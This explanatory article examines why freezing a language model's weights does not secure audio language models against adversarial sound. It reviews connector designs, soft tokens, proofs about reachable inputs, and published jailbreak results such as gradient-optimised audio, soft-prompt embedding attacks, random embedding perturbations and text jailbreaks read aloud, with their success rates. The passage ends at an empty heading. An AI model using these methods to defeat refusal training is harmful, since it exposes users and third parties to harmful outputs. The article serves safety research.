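# Why freezing a language model does not secure it against adversarial audio

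## How is a frozen language model made to accept sound?

An audio language model takes in sound, usually along with some text, and replies in text or speech. Most of these systems begin as a large language model already trained on text. Kubo, Sun and Tang (2026) describe the usual arrangement of parts in *Symbiotic Architecture for Post-hoc Audio Extension of Frozen Language Models*. An audio encoder, which is a neural network, turns a recording into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). A connector, also called an adapter or projector, maps those vectors into the language model's input space. The language model, or backbone, then produces the answer. The backbone is frozen if its weights, the billions of numbers it acquired in training, stay unchanged while developers add the other parts.

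Researchers have built sounds that get frozen backbones to comply with requests that chat models are trained to refuse. Freezing is convenient for engineers, and it looks like a safety measure because it preserves whatever the refusal training put into the weights. Part of the explanation for the attacks is that a backbone joined to an encoder receives vectors that no typed prompt could produce.

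### Text, refusals and gradients

Before a language model processes text, software called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a row of numbers in a table, called its embedding. In Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, each row holds 2,560 numbers and the table has more than 240,000 rows. Whatever a user types, the model's layers start from a sequence of these rows. The layers output a probability for every possible next token, and the system picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

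Refusal is a learned tendency in those probabilities. After the main training, developers fine-tune the model on example conversations, and often on pairs of better and worse answers, where the better answer to a harmful request is a refusal. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) reports that all 300 refusals in its stored outputs from one audio model, Qwen2.5-Omni, opened with "I'm". A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. For a text model, every fine-tuning example was a sequence of rows from the embedding table.

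Training uses gradients to adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A gradient gives, for each weight, how much the model's error would change if that weight moved slightly. The same calculation works on inputs. Anyone with white-box access, meaning knowledge of the weights, can compute how to change each number in an input vector, or each sample of a recording, to make a chosen reply more probable. Freezing the weights does not block this calculation. Connector training relies on it, because the error is measured at the backbone's output and the gradient has to travel back through all the frozen layers to reach the connector.

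### One spoken question

*Qwen-Audio* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the dimensions for an early Alibaba model of the same name. A four-second question, recorded at 16,000 samples a second, is 64,000 numbers. A standard calculation turns these into a spectrogram, which holds the energy in each of 80 frequency bands and has 400 columns, one for every 10 milliseconds. The encoder, a network of 640 million parameters that started out as part of OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, condenses the columns to one vector for every 40 milliseconds, or about 100 in all. The backbone, Qwen-7B, works with vectors of 4,096 numbers, so the question enters it as roughly 100 vectors of that size, whereas the same question typed might be a dozen tokens.

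Other designs compress the encoder's output more. *BLSP* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2023) shortens it eightfold with three convolution layers. *SALMONN* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) runs a speech encoder and a general audio encoder side by side, each producing 50 vectors a second. It reduces their combined output with a Q-Former, a small network whose trained query vectors collect information from that output. SALMONN uses one query for each third of a second, which leaves 88 vectors for half a minute of sound. *DeSTA2.5-Audio* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses 64 queries for a clip of any length.

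The simplest connector is among the newest. Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues (2026), in *Are All Models Multimodal?*, joined the encoder of Whisper-Small to Gemma-3-4B-IT with a single linear layer and froze both models. Each encoder vector $h$, 768 numbers long, becomes

$$\hat{z} = \mathrm{Norm}_{\text{out}}\big(\mathrm{Norm}_{\text{in}}(h)\,W + b\big)$$

where $W$ is a 768 × 2,560 matrix, $b$ is an offset, and the two Norm steps rescale the vectors. The team trained just under two million numbers. On clean recordings of people reading English aloud, the frozen Gemma then transcribed speech with a word error rate of 2.98%, against 4.05% for Whisper-Small's own decoder. The connector had trained on the same collection of recordings and Whisper had not, so the result shows that a linear map is enough, and says little about which system is the better recogniser. Gemma-3 had also learned from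 images, which might have prepared it for unfamiliar vectors. But Gemma-2-2B-IT, a text-only model, reached 3.24%.

A vector like $\hat{z}$ is a soft token. It has the width of an embedding and takes up one position in the input, but it need not equal any row of the embedding table. Kielian and colleagues measured how close soft tokens are to those rows by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A typical vocabulary row had a similarity of 0.55 to 0.63 with its nearest fellow row, depending on the model, while a typical soft token from speech had a similarity of 0.11 to 0.14 with its nearest row. In Gemma-2's input space, only two of 12,000 soft tokens had a vocabulary row among their ten nearest neighbours. These measurements cover 200 recordings and small models. Within that range, the backbone transcribes accurately from a part of its input space that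 text inputs never occupy.

Playable sounds can produce only some input vectors through the encoder and connector, and these vectors make up the reachable set. For example, the soft tokens from one linear connector between Whisper-Small and Gemma-2 span at most 769 of Gemma-2's 2,304 dimensions. An attacker who only has a loudspeaker is limited to the reachable set, unlike one who can edit the vectors directly.

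The system then slots the soft tokens into the user's turn of the chat format, beside the embeddings of any typed instruction, and the backbone writes its reply in the ordinary way. Lu and colleagues write each step as

$$y_i = \mathrm{LLM}(P, A, y_{<i})$$

with $P$ for the prompt embeddings, $A$ for the audio vectors and $y_{<i}$ for the reply so far. The same layers process $P$ and $A$ alike.

What the connector learns depends heavily on the replies it is trained to make the model produce. In the BLSP experiments, Wang and colleagues first trained it to make a frozen Llama-2 output the transcript. The model then tended to ignore written instructions and transcribe whatever it received, and ChatGPT, used as a judge, accepted none of its answers to general questions about speech clips. When they instead used Llama-2's own continuations of the transcript as the training target, with the model's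 weights still unchanged, ChatGPT accepted 88.5% of the answers.

### Transcripts and discrete tokens

In older voice systems, a speech recogniser writes a transcript and the language model receives only that text, with no soft tokens. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) call this a cascaded system in *AUDIOJAILBREAK*. The model therefore receives the kind of input on which it was trained to refuse. However, transcription adds delay, accumulates recognition errors and loses everything in the sound except the words. Lu and colleagues compared a transcribe-first system built on Llama-3.1 with DeSTA2.5-Audio, which has the same backbone. On tasks about manner of speaking, such as emotion, the transcribe-first system scored 40.5 and DeSTA2.5-Audio scored 63.7. On VoiceBench, a test of spoken instructions that depends mostly on the words, the transcribe-first system scored 77.5 and DeSTA2.5-Audio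 scored 74.5.

Models with discrete audio tokens, such as SpeechGPT, divide speech into short segments and assign each to one of a fixed set of units, which are added to the vocabulary as tokens. This limits audio input to sequences of those tokens, but the model needs embeddings for them, so developers cannot leave it completely unchanged. According to Chen and colleagues, continuous-input models are the most common kind, partly because assigning a sound to the nearest unit discards information.

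When a detector finds speech in the recording, DeSTA2.5-Audio transcribes it with Whisper and gives the backbone the transcript as ordinary embeddings alongside the 64 soft tokens. On the VoiceBench questions drawn from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, it scored 98.3 and the transcribe-first system scored 98.1. Both systems received the requests as text, so DeSTA2.5-Audio's score does not show how safely it would respond to the soft tokens alone.

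### Three meanings of "frozen"

Papers use the word for arrangements that differ a good deal in what happens to the backbone.

In the strictest designs, the backbone never changes while developers add sound, and often the connector is the only part they train. BLSP, DeSTA2.5-Audio and the linear bridge of Kielian and colleagues all work this way. *Does Translation-Enhanced Speech Encoder Pre-training Affect Speech LLMs?* (2026) also takes this approach, using a small connector to join a Whisper-type encoder to Llama-3.2. But the backbone's training before it is frozen still matters. The BLSP team started from the plain Llama-2-7B and fine-tuned all of it on Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instruction examples, before freezing it. The team notes that it could have used Meta's official chat version instead. BLSP therefore did not inherit any refusals that version may have had.

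Tencent's Freeze-Omni also keeps its backbone, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, frozen throughout, but trains more of the surrounding system. In *Freeze-Omni*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained the encoder and connector together, then froze those too and trained a set of vectors that are placed before each question and lead the model to answer it. These vectors form a soft prompt, which is a sequence of soft tokens found by optimisation and fed into a model with fixed weights. Attacks on the embeddings of text models also use soft prompts.

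SALMONN belongs to a group of models that are frozen only in a looser sense. Its developers describe the language model, a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, as frozen, but they add low-rank adapters (LoRA). A low-rank adapter leaves a weight matrix $W$ in place and adds the product of two thin trained matrices, so the layer computes with $W + sBA$, where $s$ scales the addition. The adapters and the Q-Former together have about 33 million parameters, 0.24% of the model, but training them on speech recognition and captioning was enough to make SALMONN sometimes disregard a new instruction and carry out a familiar task instead. When Tang and colleagues turned $s$ down, SALMONN regained question answering and storytelling but became considerably worse at the trained tasks. Its successor, *SALMONN-2* (2026), uses low-rank adapters in both training stages.

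In other systems, the language model is frozen for only part of training. Chu and colleagues froze Qwen-7B while they trained Qwen-Audio's encoder, then froze the encoder and trained the language model to make the chat version. *Audio Flamingo 3* (2025) keeps the backbone frozen for two stages and uses full fine-tuning in the next. *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes freezing the model late in training to protect multimodal abilities it already has, so the preserved weights are no longer those of a text model.

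Two well-known systems train the language model itself rather than keeping it frozen. *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu et al., 2024) lists the language model's parameters among the trainable ones and describes no frozen stage. *LLaMA-Omni* presents a model that answers speech without a transcription step. The survey *WavChat* (2024) reports that the model's developers trained its connector and language model together.

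| Model | Parts trained when adding sound | Original backbone weights |
|---|---|---|
| BLSP | Connector | Frozen, after text fine-tuning |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | Connector | Frozen |
| Linear bridge (Kielian and colleagues) | One linear layer with its normalisations | Frozen |
| Freeze-Omni | Encoder, connector, soft prompt, speech output | Frozen |
| SALMONN, SALMONN-2 | Connector, low-rank adapters | Fixed, with trained additions |
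| Qwen-Audio-Chat | Encoder, then backbone | Frozen in the first stage only |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | All parts, in stages | Frozen in the first two stages only |
| Qwen2-Audio | Encoder, backbone | Trained |
| LLaMA-Omni | Connector and backbone, then speech output | Trained |
| Ultravox | Not stated by Foo and Lee | Llama-3.1; status not stated |

Foo and Lee identify the backbone of Ultravox, a model that appears in many safety tests, but describe only DeSTA2.5-Audio's backbone as frozen. They report that, before any tampering, DeSTA2.5-Audio refused 87% of harmful spoken requests and Ultravox refused 83%. LLaMA-Omni refused so rarely that they dropped it from the study. Freezing may not explain the gap, because the models differ in many other ways, including DeSTA's use of a transcript.

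### Why developers freeze the backbone

Developers freeze the backbone partly to save money and data. Training DeSTA2.5-Audio updated only 131 million of its 8.8 billion parameters and took five days on eight graphics processors. Wang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning a backbone safely would take about a million hours of spoken question-and-answer data, which few groups can collect. They trained Freeze-Omni, which keeps its backbone frozen, on 60,000 conversations and 110,000 hours of transcribed speech. Freezing saves only some of the computation, because every training step still runs the full backbone forwards and backwards.

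The other reason is that training on audio tasks can make a model forget what it could do before, and low-rank adapters do not prevent this. Kubo and colleagues used such adapters to train a Qwen3 model on audio. Its score on GSM8K, a text-only set of school mathematics problems, fell from 57.8 to 2.0, even though its original weights were unchanged. This is a harsh case because the model had only 0.6 billion parameters and 90% of the training mix was speech recognition. Larger models can also lose ability. In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, SALMONN followed instructions about the format of its answers at a rate 50% below that of its backbone, while DeSTA2.5-Audio matched its backbone.

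Kubo and colleagues propose a design that removes the risk for text. Each layer of a language model stores two vectors per input position, a key and a value, that later positions use. In their symbiotic architecture, a separate network called the injector writes keys and values for the audio into that store, and the backbone never processes the audio vectors. Without audio, the computation is the same as the original model's, so the text scores are guaranteed to be identical. The injector also makes up for a weakness of strict freezing. On questions about everyday sounds, the error rate was 62.6% for a frozen backbone with an ordinary connector, 47.1% for the symbiotic version, and 45.4% for the version with low-rank adapters.

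Tonmoy, Hoque and colleagues (2026), in *Modality-Gated Deep Adapters*, get a similar guarantee in a different way, for a search embedding model, not a chat model. They point out that low-rank adapters run on every input, so they change what the model computes even on plain text. Their own adapters sit in every layer but run only when the input contains audio. Each layer then passes on $h + A(h)$, where $h$ is the layer's output and $A(h)$ is the adapter's contribution. Without audio, it passes on just $h$, so the model's output matches the original's bit for bit, however long the adapters have trained. When there is audio, the adapters act on the whole sequence, including any text.

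## What does freezing guarantee, and what does it leave open?

With no audio in the input, a frozen backbone computes exactly what it computed before anyone attached an encoder. Write $E(x)$ for the sequence of embedding rows that a text $x$ turns into. Freezing keeps the weights and the embedding table fixed, so the probability of any reply $y$ stays the same:

$$p_{\text{after}}(y \mid E(x)) = p_{\text{before}}(y \mid E(x)) \quad \text{for every text } x$$

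This holds without any experiment, and it rules out drops in performance on text tasks like those Kubo and colleagues measured after audio training with low-rank adapters.

The guarantee covers both refusals and weaknesses. If the backbone refused a typed request 97 times in 100, it still does, and a typed jailbreak that worked before still works. The guarantee applies only when the whole input is the same text, including the system prompt, the chat formatting and all earlier turns. If the conversation includes even one second of earlier sound, the guarantee no longer applies, because every position in a language model draws on the positions before it.

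Refusal training and safety tests for a text model use only sequences of the form $E(x)$. If an audio system passes in soft tokens that match no text, the model still produces a reply, but the equation above does not constrain that reply. Refusals may well carry over, since connector training often pushes the model to treat a spoken question like its transcript. Freezing does not guarantee this, because it depends on how the model generalises.

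### A model with one input number

A toy model illustrates the gap. Suppose each input is a single number $e$, the vocabulary has two words with embeddings −1 and 1, and the model refuses whenever the margin $g(e) = e^2 - 0.5$ is positive. Both words have a margin of 0.5, so the model refuses both, and a tester who tried the whole vocabulary would find nothing wrong. But the model answers any input between about −0.71 and 0.71, including $e = 0$, where the margin is −0.5.

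Now attach an encoder and leave $g$ alone. An encoder that can output 0 exposes the gap. An encoder that snaps every sound to −1 or 1 does not. Nor does an encoder whose outputs stay between 0.8 and 1, where the margin is never below $0.8^2 - 0.5 = 0.14$. The backbone is the same in each case, and only the reachable set $R$ differs. The system refuses every sound if

$$\min_{e \in R} g(e) > 0$$

Freezing fixes $g$, but the encoder, the connector and the sounds an attacker can play determine $R$. Retraining the connector can therefore open or close a gap without changing the backbone, and a safety result for one speech system may not hold for another with the same frozen weights.

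Transcribe-first systems are the real counterpart of the snapping encoder. In *VoiceBench*, Chen, Yue and colleagues (2024) built one from Whisper and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gave it 520 harmful requests. It refused 96.54% of them when typed and 98.08% when spoken. LLaMA-Omni, which started from the same language model but receives soft tokens, refused 98.46% when typed and 11.35% when spoken. Its developers also trained the backbone, so the soft tokens may not be the whole cause of the gap. Snapping also has a limit that the toy model does not show. Real models answer some text sequences they should refuse, and a transcriber can output those sequences.

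### Gradients and the points between words

The number of possible sounds does not by itself explain the vulnerability, because text also has far too many possible inputs for anyone to train on them all. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can form $32{,}000^{10}$ sequences, or about $10^{45}$, while a four-second recording of 64,000 16-bit samples has around $10^{308{,}000}$ possibilities. Models refuse harmful text requests they have never seen because training on some sentences generalises to similar ones.

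More importantly, an attacker can now follow the gradient. In the toy model, the slope of $g$ at 1 is 2, so a slightly smaller $e$ has a slightly smaller margin, and repeated small steps lead into the gap. The slope doesn't help someone who can only type, because the only other word is at −1 and has the same margin. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about images. It reports that adversarial images are "orders of magnitude simpler to create" than adversarial text because pixels are close to continuous. Search methods for adversarial text often miss prompts known to exist.

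Continuous inputs can also lie between word embeddings, where they can direct a model in ways no single word can. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) put one free vector in front of a frozen Llama-3.1-8B and used gradients to adjust only that vector, separately for each text. The model could then reproduce passages of up to 1,568 tokens, with 99% of tokens correct when each prediction followed the true preceding text. With random words the limit was 792 tokens, so familiarity with ordinary prose explains only part of the result. Choosing one token from the model's vocabulary of 128,256 takes about 17 bits, while the free vectors supplied nearly 4,900 bits on average for passages from books. The experiment did not involve refusals, but it shows how much one input vector can control while the weights stay fixed.

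*Prefix-Tuning* (2021) ranks ways of steering a fixed model by their expressive power. Typed prompts are the least expressive, because each vector has to match a real word, followed by free input vectors and then free vectors at every layer. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) notes that using free vectors at every layer matched full fine-tuning on text generation with 0.1% as many trained parameters. Genewein and Ruoss (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, found that free vectors could steer even untrained networks, by changing their internal activations in ways that real tokens could not.

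This ranking suggests that the symbiotic architecture might help attackers as well as developers, because it feeds vectors into every layer of a frozen backbone. Kubo and colleagues suggest that an ordinary connector did worse on everyday sounds because input vectors alone give limited control over the backbone. They did not test refusals, so it is unclear whether the extra control also helps attackers.

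### Is there always an input that works?

If an attacker can set the input vectors directly, mathematics gives a reason to expect gaps in any model of the usual design. Earlier proofs that soft prompts can make a transformer compute almost anything relied on particular weights, which, as *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) notes, training might never produce. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove a result that holds however the model was trained.

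Most transformers are built from blocks that normalise their input, apply some continuous function $f$, and add the result to the original input:

$$g(x) = f(\mathrm{Norm}(x)) + x$$

Here $g$ is a block's output, not the refusal margin. To get a chosen output $y$, an attacker needs an $x$ that satisfies $x = y - f(\mathrm{Norm}(x))$. Normalised vectors have bounded length, so $f(\mathrm{Norm}(x))$ is never longer than some number $M$. The right-hand side therefore maps the ball of radius $\lVert y \rVert + M$ into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a ball to itself leaves at least one point unmoved, and that point is the required $x$. The argument extends to sequences of vectors and to stacks of blocks. Jiang and Haghtalab demonstrated this on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, by finding input vectors whose final-layer output decoded to a 37-word sentence from a 2025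 newspaper article, which could not have been in GPT-2's training data.

Changing the weights does not remove such inputs, so further refusal training would not either. But the theorem does not show that an attack on a voice assistant is practical. It assumes control of every input vector, including those for the system prompt, and it covers the output of a single pass, whereas chat models generate replies one token at a time. It also gives no efficient way to find the input. And the required vectors may be longer than a connector can produce, especially if the connector ends by rescaling its output, as the linear bridge between Whisper and Gemma does.

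A model with a limited input length accepts only finitely many typed prompts, so those prompts can produce only finitely many internal states. Researchers often steer a model by adding a vector to its internal activations, which can stop it from refusing requests. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, with probability one, steering puts the model in a state that no prompt can reproduce exactly. They warn against treating successful steering as evidence that users could do the same by typing. The same caution applies to attacks that edit a speech system's input vectors, because the edited vectors may be ones that no audio could produce.

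### Do encoders produce only speech-like vectors?

A narrow reachable set would protect the model if it excluded the dangerous vectors. A defender of freezing could still argue that it does, because the developers trained the encoder and connector on speech. Perhaps everything they output therefore resembles speech, which the backbone handles sensibly. The system would then be like the encoder whose outputs stay between 0.8 and 1.

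But it assumes more than tests on ordinary speech can show, because an encoder accepts any waveform, including noise and silence. In *Audio Is the Achilles’ Heel*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) typed harmful questions to four open audio models and attached recordings with no speech in them. With the typed questions unchanged, the attack success rate for Qwen-Audio changed by up to 32.58 percentage points, depending on the type and length of the sound. Random noise had a marked effect on all four models. Silence affected the two Qwen models but barely changed the two versions of SALMONN. None of the four has a strictly frozen backbone, so the size of the effect might differ in a frozen model, but in these models meaningless sound did reach the language model and change how often it refused.

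Speech-like vectors also need not resemble word vectors. In the Whisper-to-Gemma bridge, even ordinary speech gives the backbone vectors unlike those on which it learned to refuse. To show that an encoder's output range is narrow enough to be safe, a developer would need a lower bound on the refusal margin over every playable sound, which a set of ordinary recordings cannot provide.

### What if text can break the model anyway?

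Typed jailbreaks already work on many chat models, which makes attacks through audio look less important. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve audio models with persuasive rewordings of harmful requests. When typed, the rewordings succeeded for 86.3% of requests on average, although a request counted as a success if any of 40 versions worked. Freezing a backbone with this weakness does not remove it, and an attacker who can type may have no reason to use sound.

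But fixing the text problem would not fix the audio one. The toy model refuses both words, so it has no text problem, yet it still has the gap at 0. The attacker may also be someone other than the user. Carlini and colleagues distinguish a malicious user from a malicious third party, who plants content that an honest user's assistant will later process. For a voice assistant, that content could be the soundtrack of a video whose maker may have no way to type anything to the model.

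Carlini and colleagues also conjectured that better text attacks would eventually match the image attacks, since the images had shown that harmful input vectors exist. The proof by Mishra and colleagues weakens that inference, because one kind of input may reach internal states that another cannot. It does not refute the conjecture, because it rules out only an exact match of internal states, and a prompt could lead to the same harmful reply through a different state.

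### Ordinary spoken requests

The points above concern the worst sound an attacker can find. Some models also have a separate problem: they refuse less often when a person speaks a harmful request in an ordinary voice. The survey *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) separates tests that read text requests aloud from tests that manipulate the sound itself. The first kind measures average behaviour on ordinary speech, so it provides little evidence about the minimum over the reachable set.

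The main experiment by Yang and colleagues is of the first kind. They converted 350 harmful questions to speech with Google's synthesiser and asked each one five times. An attack counted as successful if an automated judge rated at least one of the five answers harmful. They also gave the same questions as text to each audio model and to a text model they treated as its backbone. The table gives the attack success rates when every version came with a request for detailed steps.

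| Audio model | Text backbone, typed | Audio model, typed | Audio model, spoken | Backbone during audio training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 21.81% | 44.00% | 77.24% | Trained in the second stage |
| Qwen2-Audio | 21.81% | 28.48% | 56.67% | Trained |
| SALMONN-7B | 80.86% | 63.90% | 67.33% | Fixed, with low-rank adapters |
| SALMONN-13B | 76.38% | 70.29% | 75.33% | Fixed, with low-rank adapters |

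The four models average 69.14% on spoken questions. For the two Qwen models, the spoken rate is on average 45.15 points above the text model's rate on typed questions. This difference has two parts. Even on typed questions, Qwen-Audio does about 22 points worse than the text model, a loss that freezing rules out. Asking the questions in speech instead of text adds another 33 points, an increase that the guarantee does not cover. For Qwen2-Audio, the two parts are about 7 and 28 points.

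Yang and colleagues conclude that multimodal training "diluted" the backbone's safety. However, their text model was Qwen-7B-Chat, while Qwen-Audio began from Qwen-7B, which the VoiceBench team also lists as Qwen2-Audio's base. Some of the gap on typed questions may therefore come from refusal training that the audio models never had. The SALMONN results are weak evidence about lost refusals because the Vicuna backbones had no safety training, and SALMONN's lower rates are partly due to irrelevant answers. Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro, which has a separate safety filter, had a rate of only 1.81% on spoken questions. The study therefore documents weak refusal of spoken requests in well-known open models, but none of them combines a strictly frozen backbone with refusal training.

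Freeze-Omni comes closer, because its backbone is a frozen chat model. Peng and colleagues gave it 246 plain harmful requests, of which 9.8% succeeded when typed and 13.0% when spoken, so most refusals carried over. They also tried an established text jailbreak, which never worked when typed but succeeded for 98.4% of requests when a synthesiser read the same text aloud. Freezing the weights did not prevent this failure, though it probably did not cause it either, since LLaMA-Omni, whose backbone was trained, went from 0% to 93.1%.

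A model's refusal of harmful requests in ordinary speech doesn't show that it will refuse them in optimised audio either. In the same benchmark, plain requests succeeded against Qwen2-Audio 6.9% of the time when typed and 7.3% when spoken, a much smaller gap than Yang and colleagues found using different questions and five attempts at each. When Peng and colleagues used white-box access to optimise the audio, the success rate rose from 7.3% to 82.9%.

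## How completely do embedding attacks bypass refusals in text models?

Researchers developed soft prompts as an efficient way to adapt a language model to a new task without changing its weights. Two such methods date from 2021. Prompt tuning trains a short sequence of vectors, called soft tokens, that the model receives with every input, and prefix tuning trains similar vectors for every layer. *Prefix-Tuning* suggests that leaving the weights unchanged may help a model handle subjects missing from the new task's examples, because the model keeps what it learned from general text. Prefix tuning performed about as well as inserting small trained networks between the layers, with far fewer trained parameters.

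### From adaptation to attack

An embedding-space attack can use the same procedure with a different goal. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights, which stay fixed, $s$ for the soft prompt, $x$ for an input and $y$ for the reply that the person running the optimisation wants. In both cases the search is for

$$\max_{s} \sum_{(x,\,y)\in D} \log p_\theta(y \mid x, s)$$

In ordinary prompt tuning, the collection $D$ holds examples of a useful task, such as tables paired with descriptions. In a safety test, it holds requests that the model would refuse, paired with replies that comply. Tuning on a single request produces an individual attack, while tuning on many produces a universal attack, and testers can try the same soft prompt on requests outside $D$.

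Even harmless uses of the method can produce what looks like an attack. Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025), in *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, trained 4,800 soft tokens to get three image-and-text models to generate, detect or classify 40 kinds of object. When training started from an unrelated word, a soft token could stay close to that word and still do its job, so a token's nearest word is a poor guide to its effect. For example, one token whose nearest word was "cat" made the image generator Stable Diffusion draw a vase. The team compares these tokens to adversarial attacks on the part of the model that reads text.

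### The 2024 experiments

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) used the method to test refusals in *Soft Prompt Threats*. They froze each model's weights, added soft tokens to a harmful request and optimised only those tokens, with no limit on how far the vectors could move. The February 2024 preprint and the version published at the NeurIPS conference later that year report largely different experiments.

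In the preprint, Schwinn and colleagues used 520 harmful requests to attack four models of about seven billion parameters: Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and Llama Guard, a version of Llama built to screen conversations for unsafe content. Individual attacks reached a cumulative success rate of 100% on every model except Vicuna, where one setting reached 99.4%. Universal attacks fitted to half of the requests came close to 100% on the other half.

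The conference version uses requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and includes two models trained with circuit breaking, a method meant to make them resist attacks. Individual attacks again reached 100% on all the models, including these two, whereas three automated attacks that search for adversarial text never succeeded against the protected Llama 3. The embedding attack also reached 100% on Llama-3-70B, a model ten times the size. On requests that the optimisation had not used, universal attacks succeeded 91.6% of the time against Llama 2, 97.5% against the protected Mistral and 96.25% against the protected Llama 3. The team allowed a longer search on the protected models, which may be why their rates are higher than Llama 2's.

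Fine-tuning can also remove refusals, by changing the model's weights. Schwinn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on a public collection of conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers. The fine-tuned model then complied with 88.8% of the held-out requests, compared with 91.6% for the universal attack, which needed less memory and fewer steps. In the preprint, the figures are 88.8% for fine-tuning and 93.6% for the attack. The fine-tuning figure is oddly identical in both versions, even though they use different requests and different scoring, so it may have been copied from one to the other. Either way, the two methods are only a few points apart, and more fine-tuning might close the gap.

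### One success in many tries

A 100% success rate can describe quite different levels of risk, depending on how many tries the attacker gets. For the main results in the conference version, the team tested each attack at 20 points during optimisation and counted a request as broken if any of the 20 answers was harmful.

The preprint also reports a stricter measure for individual attacks, which counts only the first response during the optimisation that began as intended. In one setting on Llama 2, this response succeeded 68.5% of the time, while the cumulative rate was 100%. The two measures were close on the other models. For universal attacks, the preprint also gives the success rate of the final soft prompt, which worked less often than earlier ones. An attacker who must choose one version in advance may therefore succeed less often than the cumulative rate suggests.

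Repeated tries raise the success rate even if the attack itself gets no better. If each try works with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries works is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 5\%$ and $k = 20$, the formula gives 64%. It does not describe these experiments exactly, because successive stages of one optimisation are not independent, but extra tries can only raise a cumulative rate.

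In a different test, Schwinn and colleagues attacked a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Without an attack, this version answered 3.6% of 55 questions about the books correctly, while the ordinary Llama 2 answered 34.5%. Under the best standard embedding attack, at least one attempt gave the right answer for 25.5% of the questions. This rose to 30.9% when the team also read answers from the model's intermediate layers. But sampling 100 random answers per question, with no attack, produced the right answer at least once for 27.8% of them. Repeated sampling alone could therefore achieve much of what looked like the effect of the attack.

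The right measure depends on the attacker's position. People who run a model on their own computers can try many versions of an attack and keep whichever works, so the cumulative rate is a good measure of their chances. Someone who plays a recording to another person's assistant may get only one try and see no reply, so the single-try rate is more relevant.

### What counts as a harmful answer

The preprint counted an attack as successful unless the answer contained a phrase from a list of typical refusals, such as an apology. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that this method counts nonsense without an apology as harmful and a harmful answer that opens with an apology as a refusal. For the conference version, they used HarmBench's judge, a language model that classifies answers as harmful or not. The individual attacks still reached 100% success, so the keyword list alone does not explain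 the earlier result.

The team also measured perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to a language model, to check whether the answers were nonsense. Answers given under attack had lower perplexity than ordinary answers on every model, so they were not random strings of words, though repetitive text can also have low perplexity. A separate classifier rated the attacked answers of Llama 2 and Mistral significantly more toxic than their usual ones, but showed no significant change for Vicuna.

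Neither version checked whether the answers were correct, so confident instructions that would not work count the same as working ones. The rates measure how often the models stopped refusing, which is what matters in a study of refusals, but they overstate the practical harm by an unknown amount.

### Newer models

Llama 2 and Vicuna date from 2023, and results on newer models are less uniform. *Embedding Poisoning* (2025) reports that changing embeddings achieved success rates of up to 96.43% across six open models with safety training, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. That figure is the highest in the study, so it is a poor guide to the typical rate.

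In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) report separate results for six open models. They ran the soft prompt attack on each model with the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, another public benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the answers, and the researchers then read every answer it marked as harmful. They also recorded how often each model complied with the plain request. Both columns of the table count a model as complying with a request if any of 20 answers was harmful.

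| Model | Plain request | With soft prompt attack | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 58% | +50 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13% | 95% | +82 |
| Phi-4-mini | 16% | 75% | +59 |
| GLM-4-9B | 56% | 88% | +32 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 97% | 100% | +3 |
| Mistral-7B | 99% | 70% | −29 |

Average compliance under attack is 81%, but this includes SmolLM3 and Mistral-7B, which comply with nearly everything even without the attack. Their results are therefore almost no evidence about bypassing refusals, and the attack actually made Mistral-7B comply less often. The three models that usually refuse complied with 8% to 16% of the same requests without the attack and an average of 76% with it. This is a severe failure, but it is well short of a complete bypass.

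Several differences could explain why Llama-3.1-8B resisted on 42 requests in the 2026 test when the 2024 attacks succeeded on every request. The 2026 test used the same soft prompt for all 20 answers, so the extra tries sampled only the randomness in the model's replies. Dubey and colleagues found that further tries with the older attacks did not help. The 2024 team could count a success from any of 20 stages of the optimisation. The requests also differed, and one that none of the older attacks broke on Llama-3.1-8B asks for a guide to treating someone with schizophrenia, which a model might answer harmlessly without refusing. Finally, Dubey and colleagues were comparing the soft prompt attack with their own method, and may have put less effort into making the soft prompt attack work well.

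The researchers' own method changes the input vectors at random, without using gradients. It eventually bypassed refusals for all 100 requests on all six models. Five of the models took fewer than two tries per request on average. Qwen2.5-1.5B took an average of nine, with 93 requests succeeding within 20 tries and the last seven taking up to 160. The reported success rate for that model is therefore 93% or 100%, depending on whether the researchers stop at 20 tries or 160. Because the changes are random, the result suggests that vectors that bypass refusals are common around ordinary prompts, at least in models this small (1.5 to 9 billion parameters). Neither study tested the strongest open models of 2026.

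### What a soft prompt can and cannot do

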